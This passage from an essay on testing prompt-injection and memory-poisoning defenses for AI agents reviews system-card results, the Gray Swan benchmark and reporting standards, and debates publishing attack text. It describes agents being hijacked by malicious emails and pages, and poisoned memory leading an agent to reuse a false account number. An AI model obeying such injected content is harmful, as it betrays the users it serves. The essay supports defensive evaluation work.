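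Anthropic reports adaptive tests separately. For coding, Gray Swan uses an automated attacker that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from people. The card also covers adaptive attacks on agents that operate a computer through its screen. The web browsing tests use attacks from earlier tests on Claude Opus 4.7 rather than Gray Swan's benchmark. All of these tests run with and without safeguards against prompt injection.

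That distinction matters for the headline about Opus 5, which refers to attacks succeeding in none of 129 browsing scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of 2.9%. A result of zero can also depend heavily on safeguards. VentureBeat reported that attempts to hijack the browsing agent of an earlier model, Opus 4.8, succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The rate was zero with safeguards on and extended reasoning off.

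Anthropic has since published newer system cards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test, but also reports that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. The Mythos 5.2 card, which Mowshowitz reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), also has a section on prompt injection.

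OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 contained much less. According to VentureBeat, its one section on prompt injection reported tests of known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services. It gave a single robustness score, so readers could not see what an attacker who adapts would achieve. OpenAI has since released several newer models, and its reporting may have changed.

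For Google, the most useful account is still the 2025 study of Gemini by Shi and colleagues. It compares adaptive with non-adaptive attacks and shows the effect of adding a defense, but it covers Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, which are now old. The recent figure for Gemini 3.7 Flash appears in a competitor's system card.

The Gray Swan benchmark, in which the British and American institutes took part, gives developers a shared test of coding, tool use and computer use that an outside company runs. Neither the benchmark nor the companies' tests described here include a case in which content enters memory in one session and causes harm in another. A developer choosing a model for the print shop's assistant could use these tests to learn how often the model follows a malicious email immediately, but not how often it saves a false account number and uses it in April.

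### What a useful report contains

No single guide covers everything a reader needs to judge a memory defense, so the table combines published recommendations with examples of good practice.

| What to report | Source |
|---|---|
| The threat model | Carlini and colleagues recommend stating it precisely |
| The strongest attack found, with its budget | Nasr and colleagues recommend adaptive attacks with substantial resources; Anthropic gives results by number of attempts |
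| Attacks by people who know the defense | Nasr and colleagues recommend this to companies, and recommend that academic developers try to break their own defenses by hand |
| How testers counted successes | Nasr and colleagues warn about automated judges and checked their own results by hand |
| Results for each attack and model | Carlini and colleagues recommend counting case by case; Louck gives results for each model |
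| Confidence intervals | Louck gives Wilson intervals |
| Active safeguards | Anthropic states which were on |
| Utility | Bhowmik recommends several measures; Piet and colleagues measure each kind of task |
| Routes nobody tested | Maloyan and Namiot list the combinations they leave out |
| Components that the defense has to trust | Louck and Maloyan and Namiot list theirs |
| Changes that require a new test | Piet and colleagues name new models, defenses and memory designs |

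Separate results for each model can reveal failures that an average hides. In Louck's tests, a detector based on a language model reduced the average attack success rate from 31% to 11%. On GPT-5, however, it flagged nothing, and attacks succeeded just as often as without it.

Reports should give the number of different cases beside each interval, and how many times testers ran each case. Otherwise, readers can't tell 200 different emails from 20 emails run ten times each. The attack success rate without the defense is just as important, because it shows how many trials gave the defense something to stop.

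Maloyan and Namiot have a good way to report untested routes. Their table combines five places where malicious content can persist, such as memory or a scheduled job, with five degrees of separation between where it enters and where it takes effect. Of the 25 combinations, they mark 14 as out of scope and five as impossible. Earlier work covers two, and their own examples cover four. The table makes it easy to see that 14 of the 20 possible routes remain unexamined.

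A defense that depends on the model's judgment, such as a warning, should be retested when the model changes. A gate enforced by software depends less on the model, but a new tool could give the agent a way around it. New attacks are also a reason to retest, even if the product hasn't changed, as the two figures for Opus 5 show.

Publishing a test plan before running the test, as Maloyan and Namiot did, makes it harder to change the measure of success afterward or omit an attack that worked.

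### Should researchers publish their attacks?

Other people can check a claim of zero successes only if they can run the defense and attack it themselves. Nasr and colleagues ask developers to release their code and make defenses easy to try out. They accept that criminals could misuse the automated attack they developed, but argue that keeping it private would be more dangerous because developers would continue to deploy defenses that only appear to work.

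Isolated demonstrations of attacks have had limited value. Piet and colleagues describe a series of memory attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini that drew brief attention before the companies fixed them, without anyone measuring how widespread the weakness was. A lack of evidence can also keep a defense from being adopted. Maloyan and Namiot report that OpenClaw's maintainers declined a community proposal for defenses like those in their paper because the proposal lacked empirical support.

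Publishing attack text is most dangerous when the text already works. Pulipaka and colleagues found that attacks developed in simulation can also work on real products. Gray Swan selected its 1,804 attacks because they work on many models, which would also make them useful to criminals. Publishing attacks also makes a benchmark less informative over time, because developers can train their models on them. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating any particular set of attacks as the target for a defense.

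However, secrecy has limited benefits. Even attackers who knew nothing about MELON usually got past it, and strong attacks can cost very little to develop. Withholding attack text probably delays people who can only copy it more than it delays people who can write their own.

The case for publication is strongest for the defense's code, the threat model and the full results, and weakest for working attack text against a product whose developer hasn't had time to respond. Researchers can often make a test reproducible without releasing anything harmful. For example, Maloyan and Namiot's tests use harmless markers in place of stolen data and a web address that nobody owns.

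It is harder to decide whether to release programs that search for attacks, because a tester and a criminal would use them in the same way. Piet and colleagues released their program, which is built around a simulated email assistant. An attacker would have to adapt it to a real product, while a developer can use it immediately to test a new memory defense.
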